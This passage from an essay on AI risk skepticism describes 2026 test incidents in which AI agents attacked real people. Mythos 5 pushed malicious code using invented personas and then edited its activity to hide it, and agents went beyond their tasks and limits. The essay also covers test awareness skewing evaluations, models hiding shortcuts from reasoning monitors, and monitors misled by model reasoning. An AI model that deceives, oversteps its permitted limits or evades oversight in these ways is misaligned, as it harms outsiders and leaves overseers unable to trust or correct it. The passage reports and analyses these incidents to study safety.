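The evidence about motive is more mixed. LeCun argued that a machine would not try to control resources unless somebody built the urge into it. Nobody gave these agents an urge to break into Hugging Face. The goal of passing a test was enough, much as one would expect from Barrat's argument. But that goal was minor, and the agents didn't act as if they put their own survival first. Some knowingly risked failing their own tasks to get information for the other agents. METR did not investigate whether they would have done something worse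 in other circumstances.

Of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. Only a small minority of the agents OpenAI launched ever reached the board. Most of the others never faced the choice, so the fact that they didn't join doesn't show that they would have refused. These counts are rough, because METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts.

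### A test that reached real people

On July 28, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of their test systems, where AI agents were supposed to be attacking a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Nine of these were among the 43 runs involving Anthropic's model Mythos 5, and the tenth was among the 35 involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

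In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty". The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

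At first, AISI could not tell whether the model knew its targets were real, because its reasoning had called them "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by returning the model to a point just before the attack. They edited the model's summary of its progress to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise, then let it continue in a simulation that could not affect anyone.

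When asked after about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning". It often gave invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and these always favoured continuing the task. For example, it took the maintainer's use of an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. The researchers think the motive was to finish the task, though they had no information about the model's training and had to rely heavily on its own statements.

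This experiment is good evidence against Chorost's hope that a machine would learn that an act is wrong before it could commit it. Mythos 5 could describe the attack as wrong and still carry it out. The experiment also weakens Pinker's argument that a doom scenario requires a brilliant system to make an elementary mistake about what people want, because the model could assess the situation correctly when asked. However, a plain prohibition prevented the attack in 22 of 25 samples, which gives some support to people who trust simple safeguards.

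Anthropic has also investigated four incidents in its own testing that caused real harm. Its model Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share a name with the fictional target of an exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In an incident separate from AISI's, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used what it gained to enter a security company's database. It also sought resources, trying to find money for something it needed, but only as a step towards completing its exercise. A third system stopped once it realised that its targets were real, but it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran the episode.

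### How much do the test conditions explain?

A skeptic can accept all of this and still think it reveals little about AI outside tests. Every system was working on a hacking exercise, and some had tasks with no permitted solution. In the AISI and Anthropic incidents, testers had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The systems could also reach the internet, which was intended in AISI's tests but a mistake in Anthropic's. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* concludes that models "don't necessarily go rogue on their own". AISI agrees that its choices partly enabled the behaviour, and it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe as the four it already knew about, which involved seven runs.

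The test conditions explain how the systems were able to misbehave better than they explain why they did. Switching off a filter removes an obstacle, but it doesn't give a system a reason to deceive a stranger. Impossible tasks may push a system towards cheating, but AISI found that agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. According to AISI, the harm was small partly because people were vigilant, and in several cases worse harm was only narrowly avoided.

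The hazard is the harm AI would cause with existing safeguards in place. Results obtained with the filters switched off overstate that harm for public products, but not for tests before release, in which developers routinely switch the filters off and several of these incidents happened.

None of this gives skeptics who rely on the doubt about impact much reason to change their minds. Marcus asks how a superintelligence would kill every human being, and a break-in at a technology company doesn't show how it could.

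The incidents most damage confidence in ordinary safeguards. LeCun trusted competent builders to include the obvious ones, but three of the field's most safety-conscious organisations missed something simple. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents but failed to. A partner that built tests for Anthropic left an internet connection open. AISI, whose job is to find such risks, gave its agents internet access on purpose and admits that it was too slow to reconsider this as models improved.

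### Falling attack rates in newer Claude models

After the incidents, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic separately rebuilt part of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had published the package and counted how often three of its models took a severely harmful action.

| Model | Järviniemi and colleagues | Anthropic |
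|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | no figure |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | about 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | about 30% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | about 30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | no figure |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | no figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | no figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | no figure |

The fall from 60 percent to 1 percent or less took only months. If better training caused it, that is encouraging for people who think ordinary engineering can solve the problem. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never attacked in AISI's exercises and did so about 30 percent of the time in Anthropic's, so a low rate in one set of tests does not reliably predict the rate even in another set.

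The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. A hypothetical model might attack in 60 percent of the runs where it doesn't suspect a test and in none where it does. If it suspects a test in 2 percent of runs, testers will measure an attack rate of about 59 percent (0.98 × 60). If a later version suspects a test in 98 percent of runs, they will measure about 1 percent, even though it is just as likely as before to attack when it doesn't suspect a test.

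Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic has some evidence for training, having found that adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a test kept separate from them. AISI's researchers don't rule this out, but say they can't confidently credit alignment for the fall.

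Newer models are not always safer. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra attacked more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Astra's 32 percent attack rate may be too high, though. In 89 percent of runs, it wrote that the results were fabricated, and it might be more careful if it thought real people were involved. Test awareness could therefore make the newer Claude models look safer than they are and Astra look more dangerous than it is.

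Earlier in the year, Anthropic had made progress against a milder kind of misbehaviour, cheating on computer tasks. *Section 4a*, a summary of the company's assessment of its model Mythos Preview, reports that when a prompt told models not to cheat, the older Opus 4.6 still did so at a rate of 31.6 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for Mythos Preview. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's severe incidents involved versions before the final one, according to *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology. Training and plain instructions can reduce bad behaviour, but they did not prevent Mythos 5, a later model, from having the worst record in AISI's exercises.

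### Tests that gave no warning

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and better than that of nearly all earlier Claude models. In AISI's later exercises, Mythos 5 attacked 7.5 times as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges that its audit gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It says it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

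This is strong evidence for doubting that developers can confirm whether a safeguard has worked, and a reason to be careful with later audits of the same kind. Anthropic has since rated Mythos 5.1 as better behaved than Mythos 5, and AISI's figures agree, but a good audit score would not be very reassuring by itself. Pistillo and colleagues cite a more direct test of whether developers can check their safeguards, in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned and standard evaluations could not distinguish them from ordinary products.

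Other tests have looked for sabotage, which would be much more worrying than reckless hacking. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined four models and found no confirmed case of one sabotaging safety research. In later tests, UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 started sabotage spontaneously, although Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way about twice as often as Opus 4.6. These results mildly favour the skeptics about motive, and would be stronger evidence if AISI could rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test.

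The problem extends well beyond two laboratories. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, warned in February that it had become harder to test models reliably before release. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

The institutional safeguards in that report are more encouraging, though still limited. Twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, but most such measures are voluntary. Several companies also added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This is modest evidence against the claim that companies use only the safeguards they have to. Developers can also guard against such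 misuse by removing dangerous material from a model's training data. UK AISI found in October that this worked well for biological models that anyone can download, but that the protection might not survive further training by someone determined to undo it.

### Monitors and the reasoning they read

A monitor watches what an AI system does and blocks or reports anything dangerous. Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught its first three incidents. Its new live monitors, which can stop an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. The hacking filters it ships with Fable 5, the generally available counterpart of Mythos 5, would have blocked all three incidents, and the filters in its coding products would have blocked two.

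These results support the view that workable safeguards already exist and that the problem was not switching them on. But known incidents are easier to catch than new ones, particularly with monitors built after those incidents occurred.

Another kind of monitor reads a model's written reasoning afterwards and looks for signs of sabotage or recklessness. This monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. The same reasoning had misled Anthropic's staff. In July the company said its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew this explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

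Developers can also make written reasoning less trustworthy by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly let a penalty for taking shortcuts affect the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would have overstated how well the penalty worked.

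Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The result is strong evidence that such penalties can hide a problem instead of solving it, but weak evidence about training in general, since penalising the shortcut itself is a different kind of training. Google must have had another way to detect the shortcuts, because it counted the hidden ones, but there might be no other way when a more capable model does work that people can't check.

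If written reasoning can mislead, developers might instead look inside the model using *interpretability*, the study of what the numbers in a neural network do. At level 6 on Martin's scale of difficulty, alignment needs interpretability tools. Anthropic's investigators tried these tools on the Mythos 5 incident and found only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

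The same kind of analysis had given Anthropic a clearer result in its pre-release assessment, indicating that Mythos 5 was aware that its reckless actions were transgressive while it took them. The company still did not foresee how severe the misbehaviour would be. For someone who thinks alignment is a level 6 problem, these results suggest that the necessary tools exist in an early form but that nobody should depend on them yet.

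### From present models to stronger ones

A safeguard can look successful because the system is too weak to get around it. Järviniemi and colleagues examined why models did not complete an attack. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside their task, while GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had attack rates close to zero, but GPT-5.5's result is much less reassuring because a stronger model that reasoned the same way might get past the obstacles. The researchers suggest that this may partly explain why attack rates rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then to Astra.

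Greater ability also helps a system recognise tests and produce reasoning that convinces a monitor. Both problems have already appeared in models that people can still switch off and study. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. The company did not think these errors posed significant risks at that model's level of ability, but said they showed a standard of rigour that "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

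Most of the failures, however, had ordinary causes, such as an open connection, a filter that testers had turned off, or an instruction that nobody had thought to give. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended, and AISI is adding tighter network controls and live monitoring. Engineers can fix such mistakes, just as they can now prove some properties of the software around a model. This record gives almost no support to skeptics who think safety is impossible in principle, because a careless test can fail even when a careful one would succeed.

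The evidence gives much more support to skeptics who doubt that developers will make safeguards work in practice. They can point out that the mistakes were elementary and that the organisations involved had every reason to avoid them. The tendency behind the worst behaviour will also be harder to fix than an open connection. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and could not find a single root cause. The tendency has become weaker in its newer models, and Anthropic has a plausible idea why, but without a clear cause it can't be confident that the tendency won't return in a stronger model.

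## Who has changed position since 2015, and on which question?

The incidents of 2026 did not change some people's views. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, still puts the risk of human extinction from AI close to zero, according to 环球网's *Hugging Face CEO：AI“末日风险”几乎为零 封闭开发模式更值得警惕* (2026). In September, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

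Most of the prominent people who have changed position since 2015 did so on the question of danger. Like Christiano, they changed their minds about how soon AI would become dangerous. Fewer have changed their minds about safeguards, and those who did have moved in different directions.

### What researchers have been willing to sign

In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel of leading researchers at Asilomar, in California, to discuss the long-term future of the field. Its members were skeptical of the hazard. They doubted that there would be a sudden intelligence explosion or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. But they had a modest interest in safeguards, and thought it worth studying how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems.

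By 2015 researchers' attitudes had changed. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) attributes much of the change to deep learning, which had begun to solve problems in vision and speech that researchers had struggled with for decades. In January of that year, the physicist Max Tegmark hosted a meeting in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter. It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" without committing its signers to a view about extinction. Many prominent researchers signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and LeCun.

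The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had started much of the argument, spoke at the Royal Society later in 2015. An audience member told him that people couldn't even control basic computer worms, so they would have to work with advanced AI and not necessarily contain it. Bostrom replied that people tended to fall into two camps, one that thought the problem "probably hopeless" and one that thought it "easy enough that it will be solved automatically". The first view is safeguard skepticism and the second is safeguard confidence. He complained that both camps could conclude that nobody had to make any effort now.

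In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signers agreed that the danger was serious, but the statement named no remedy, so it could attract both supporters of a ban and people who wanted better engineering. Signing would have been odd, though, for someone who thought nothing could reduce the risk. In a poll of 1,001 US voters that July, 70 percent agreed with the statement, compared with about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates a year later.

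Later statements include stronger demands. In October 2025 Bengio (2025) promoted a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. He wrote that AI could reach human level within a few years, and that moving forward safely would require robust technical guardrails and a stronger say for the public. In October 2026 Hinton and Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026). In response to that summer's incidents, the signatories also want companies to disclose breaches by their AI systems.

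The proposed remedies have gone from research, to an unspecified priority, to a conditional ban and a regulator. This doesn't show that individual researchers came to doubt technical safeguards, because different people signed different texts, and organisers who want a stronger statement can write one for people who already agree with it. Dated statements by the same person are better evidence of such a change.

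### Hinton's shrinking timetable

Geoffrey Hinton helped invent deep learning and was working at Google in 2015. At the same Royal Society meeting, he told Bostrom that he did not expect AI for decades. *Horikoshi among us today* (2015) reprints the passage of the New Yorker profile in which he said "No sooner than 2070" and then "I am in the camp that is hopeless." Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good, and Hinton answered that political systems would use it to terrorise people.

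Geoffrey Hinton was never confident about the outcome, but he has changed his view of how soon it might come. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more, and that he no longer thought so. In interviews that spring, he said this was because digital systems might learn better than brains, since thousands of copies can share at once what each has learned. In September 2026 he told the BBC that the window for a catastrophe had shrunk from 30 to 50 years, to 10 to 20, to perhaps ten or less. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026) points out that he did not explain the latest reduction. He called 10 percent a not unreasonable estimate of the chance of extinction and 1 percent a silly one, but added that nobody knows how to calculate such a figure.

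Hinton has also widened his account of the danger since 2015, when he spoke of governments misusing AI. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his warning that AI might form intermediate goals that make it "want to get rid of people", even if nobody intended harm. This claim about AI's motives is close to Barrat's argument about resources.

His view of safeguards is less clear. The New Yorker's *ARE WE DOOMED* (2024) describes an event where someone asked him how well AI safeguards worked. He was seventy-six at the time, and he answered, "My advice is to be seventy-six." By October 2026, in an interview covered by 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he was proposing that companies should have to prove a powerful model safe before release, as drug makers do. He also said that governments might have only a year or two to prepare, that AI development won't stop, and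 that people shouldn't refuse to use AI because of the risks. A briefing with US senators had left him slightly more optimistic about politics, though he noticed that the senators who came already cared.

It would be a stretch to say that Hinton has gained faith in safeguards, because a joke and a policy proposal are not really comparable. Someone can recommend drug-style approval while thinking it unlikely to succeed. His predicted dates, however, have moved by decades, and he has stated them repeatedly.

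### Bengio's two changes of mind

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, has described his change of mind in the most detail. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), an open letter to researchers dated October 8, he admits that for a long time he played down colleagues' warnings. He told himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find fixes in time. He now calls this motivated reasoning and says he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm.

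He had doubted the hazard and trusted the safeguards, and he says he stopped doing both when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. He realised that the field was much further along in building capable systems than he had assumed, and that nobody yet knew how to control them. He wrote this account almost four years later, while trying to persuade others to change their minds too, and people often remember changing their minds as a tidier process than it was.

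Yoshua Bengio later changed his mind about safeguards again, this time becoming more hopeful. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit, with $30 million from donors. According to Fortune (2025), he was responding to evidence of deception, hacking and self-preservation in the leading models. Seven months later, Fortune (2026) reported that he had become more optimistic because he saw a technical fix. Its core would be a model with no aims, which only makes honest predictions about how the world works. Developers could build more capable systems on top of it, or use it to check what AI agents are about to do.

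Nothing suggests that Bengio became less worried about the danger in the meantime. At the launch of the international safety report he chairs, he told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). In September 2026, he told the UN Security Council that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks, "yet offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). His most hopeful statement came two weeks later, in the October letter, where he wrote that he had "never been more confident" of reaching AI that people can control.

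These statements are consistent if we distinguish between kinds of safeguard. Bengio has gained confidence in his own technical approach, but he has little confidence in the companies' methods and doesn't expect governments to regulate enough in time. Someone can also become more hopeful about safeguards and more worried overall. In a hypothetical case, a person raises their estimate of the probability of the hazard from 50 to 90 percent and lowers their estimate of the chance that safeguards fail from 80 to 50 percent. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe then rises from 40 to 45 percent.

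Bengio's optimism deserves some caution because it is about a research programme, not a finished system. Critics argue that the design may prove less solid in practice or arrive too late to matter. The letter is also a recruitment appeal. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, but Bengio writes that it lacks time and people.

Bengio wrote the letter to urge people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He grants that researchers inside have information and resources that outsiders lack, and says he doesn't judge those who stay. But he thinks their safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of shipping the next model. Some had left before he asked. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains moving to the evaluator METR on similar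 grounds, arguing that competition pushes every company to underinvest in safety.

### Altman, Anthropic and MIRI

Sam Altman's public statements about regulation have changed more than his statements about the danger. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he went on to ask governments to regulate it. In May 2023 he proposed to the US Senate that an agency license the most powerful models, and he signed the extinction statement the same month. Two years later he told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

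After the incidents at his own company, Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026, "We have a choice in front of us." Bengio, who quotes the line, says Altman's speech closely resembled his own, which cited the loss of control over AI agents and the need to slow down. By the end of November Altman was proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. He has thus moved back and forth on institutional safeguards while saying much the same about the hazard. Bengio doubts that the words mean much, because he thinks the heads of the leading companies have often spoken of the risk without doing enough about it and don't act as if they believe they have a choice.

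Anthropic's position has shifted similarly. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that the company removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks. Yet in June 2026 it urged an industry-wide pause. It has changed its mind about who should hold back, but it hasn't withdrawn its claim that the danger is real.

MIRI made the most complete change. In 2015 it was working on the mathematics of aligning a superintelligence. At the end of 2020 it announced that its main research effort of the previous few years had largely failed. In January 2024 it said it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, and seek an international agreement to stop the development of ever more powerful AI. It said it was doing this because alignment research, including its own, had gone too slowly to succeed in time.

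MIRI was about as pessimistic about the hazard in 2015 as it is now, but it has since lost hope in technical research as a safeguard and turned to a treaty instead. Bengio has become more hopeful about a technical solution and less hopeful about governments. Both nevertheless agree that the leading companies should slow down, which is one reason a person's policy demands are a poor guide to which judgment changed.

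### A change of mind about dates

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is the clearest recent example of someone who has changed position on timing. In a July 2025 episode of the Limitless Podcast, he gave artificial general intelligence a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2040. He had become known for arguing that AI models lack basic abilities to learn on the job, and he recalls in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that he had been saying so for a year and a half. Early in 2026, he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

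In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 13, 2026), Patel said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem. He concedes that progress has favoured problems with checkable answers, and that there is little sign of AI coming up with profound new questions. But he thinks AI research needs such questions less than mathematics does, because researchers mostly want to know whether a new training recipe works, and they can find out by trying many recipes and combining ideas from neighbouring fields. He also cites METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing on well-specified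 tasks at twice the rate of a year earlier, and Anthropic's report that Claude was leading more than 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

This is a large change on one part of the hazard, which is when AI will become capable enough. It leaves open whether such systems will have harmful goals and whether people can control them. If Patel is right, Pinker's comparison of AI to ever-better gadgets would be hard to defend, but LeCun's argument about motive would be unaffected.

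Christiano has gone further, and his position addresses both the danger and the safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises him as giving a 50 percent chance of disaster if companies proceed as fast as they can. He wants them to pause work on better frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready, which suggests he thinks adequate safeguards are possible.

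### People who have moved little

In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They made LeCun's usual argument about evolution and added that even in the worst case robots "will remain under our command". Seven years later LeCun told Emily Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the rogue AI incidents, which he called "totally preventable" and blamed on "leaky and horribly designed" test environments (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

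Yann LeCun still rejects the idea that AI will take over, but his argument now relies more on safeguards. In 2019 he mainly claimed that machines would lack the drive to do so. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He also said that AI will improve gradually, so no superhuman system can suddenly appear and take over. He conceded, however, that today's AI does more than replay human knowledge in mathematics and software.

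LeCun is right that the test environments were poorly isolated, and Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute said much the same about theirs. But he also told Forlini that the agents "are doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do", which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that the agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task. Poor isolation explains how the agents got out, but why they tried to still needs a better explanation.

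Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, hasn't changed his position either. In 2019 he was already objecting to the term "artificial intelligence" because he expected it to cause hysteria. In an October 2026 interview, *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he calls superintelligence a science-fiction term and says that debate about it does harm once it dominates. Pinker's view of the doom scenarios has also changed little since 2015.

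| Who | Earlier position | Later position | Reason given | Judgment that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 2015: no AI before 2070, and bad uses likely | 2026: catastrophe possible within ten years | In 2023, how well digital systems can learn | Hazard, mainly its timing |
| Bengio | Before ChatGPT: risks remote, and others will fix them | 2026: danger near, a safe design possible, regulation likely to be late | ChatGPT, then model behaviour and his own research | Both |
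| Altman | 2015: probably the greatest threat to humanity, so regulate | 2025: approval before release "disastrous"; 2026: slow down | In 2025, the US lead; in 2026, loss of control over agents | Safeguards, in both directions |
| Patel | Early 2026: superintelligence most of a decade away | November 2026: by 2030 | Progress in mathematics and AI research | Hazard, its timing |
| MIRI | 2015: technical alignment research | 2024: an international halt | Research too slow | Safeguards |
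| LeCun | 2019: machines lack the drive to dominate | 2026: incidents preventable, takeover is fiction | None | Neither, though he relies more on safeguards |
| Jordan | 2019: the term "AI" will cause hysteria | 2026: superintelligence is science fiction | None | Neither |
| Pinker | 2015: fears project human psychology | 2026: most doom scenarios preposterous | None | Neither |

Of the eight, only Bengio has clearly become less worried about anything, and only about whether a technical solution exists. No equally prominent figure has gone from fearing that AI will cause extinction to dismissing the idea. But over half of the concerned participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' project lowered their estimates. People who become less worried seem to change their estimates by only a few percentage points and without announcing it publicly.

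### What an evening's argument can do

These people mostly say they changed their minds because of something AI did. Bengio cites ChatGPT, and Patel cites AI's work in mathematics. Both had already known the arguments for years. Patel had been debating them on his podcast, and Bengio had heard them from colleagues and played them down.

Newcomers may respond more to argument. On March 11, 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares 89 people's answers to the same survey before and after the event.

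The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly severe loss of power, rose from 50 to 70 percent. This overstates the effect. Participants chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range (40 to 60 percent) to the middle of the next. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 participants, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

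| Familiarity with the subject | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Familiarity had made no significant difference to people's initial estimates, so the newcomers were not simply catching up. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. That is very little evidence that experts found the case weak, because if experts who change their minds were equally likely to go either way, both would go down a quarter of the time. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more from the counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing.

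There are several reasons to discount the result. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the paper. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt they should sound more worried afterwards, even in an anonymous poll. The second survey came straight after the event, so it didn't measure whether anyone still held the new view a month later.

It also measured little about safeguards, because people had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". That rules out most institutional safeguards and leaves only what the companies do themselves, so the answers are closer to a P(hazard) than to a P(catastrophe). The best hint about safeguards comes from another question, on which 96 percent of the audience agreed afterwards that reducing the risk should be a global priority, so few of them can have thought that reducing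 it was hopeless.

The experts in Field's survey and the skeptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project already had opinions, and arguments barely changed them. That fits the Harvard pattern, in which arguments had less effect on people who had already heard more of them.

### Who gets noticed

A list of famous converts is a biased sample. Someone who becomes alarmed has a reason to tell everybody, and journalists have a reason to report it, while someone who becomes calmer may just go back to work. Suppose that out of 1,000 researchers, 100 become more worried and 100 become less worried. If 20 of the first group and 2 of the second speak out, the public will hear from ten times as many new pessimists as new optimists, although average opinion may not have changed.

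Jordan makes a harsher version of this point about the young researchers who leave AI companies. He says they know that resigning will attract attention, that it lets them feel virtuous, and that they claim to give up money while already holding stock options. That may be true of some, but Coxon gave up Anthropic shares that would have vested two months later. Jordan's criticism also doesn't explain the actions of people who stayed. Earlier resignations came with similar warnings, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. They had more to lose by endorsing it than someone who had already left.

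People who doubt the danger also have interests. LeCun complains that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", but Constantin (2026) reported in June, in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, that LeCun was raising $1 billion for a rival approach to AI. Its investors would want to hear that today's models are limited. Delangue, who finds closed development more worrying than extinction, runs a platform for sharing models openly. In 2015 the New Yorker observed, in a passage reproduced in *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), that the people who saw no problem with AI tended to work in AI. Many of the people now warning about AI also work in the field, so working in it can't be what decides someone's view.

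Interests like these can explain why a person makes a claim, but not whether it is true. Statements that go against the speaker's own interests deserve more weight, and Bengio's admission that his life's work might do harm is one of the better examples.

Repeated surveys avoid much of this problem because they also reach people who would never write an open letter. Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2022 and again in 2023. Hinton and Bengio went public with their alarm between the two surveys, but the researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar loss of power did not change.

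## Which policies follow from each doubt?

People with different beliefs can support the same policy. MIRI and Bengio, for example, both want the leading AI companies to slow down. A calculation with invented numbers shows when a doubt favours a policy and when another factor determines the choice.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a government can either pay for safety research or lead an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. Research lowers the chance that safeguards fail. A halt is also a safeguard, but because it works by keeping dangerous systems from existing, the calculation treats it as a cut in the hazard, here by two thirds. The chance of failure covers only the other safeguards.

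| | Hazard | Safeguards fail now | Safeguards fail after research | Risk now | Risk removed by research | Risk removed by a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard skeptic | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Safeguard skeptic | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.855 | 0.018 | 0.57 |
| Someone in between | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The safeguard skeptic has a strong reason to prefer the halt to research, and the person in between has a mild reason to prefer research. The hazard skeptic gains equally little from both.

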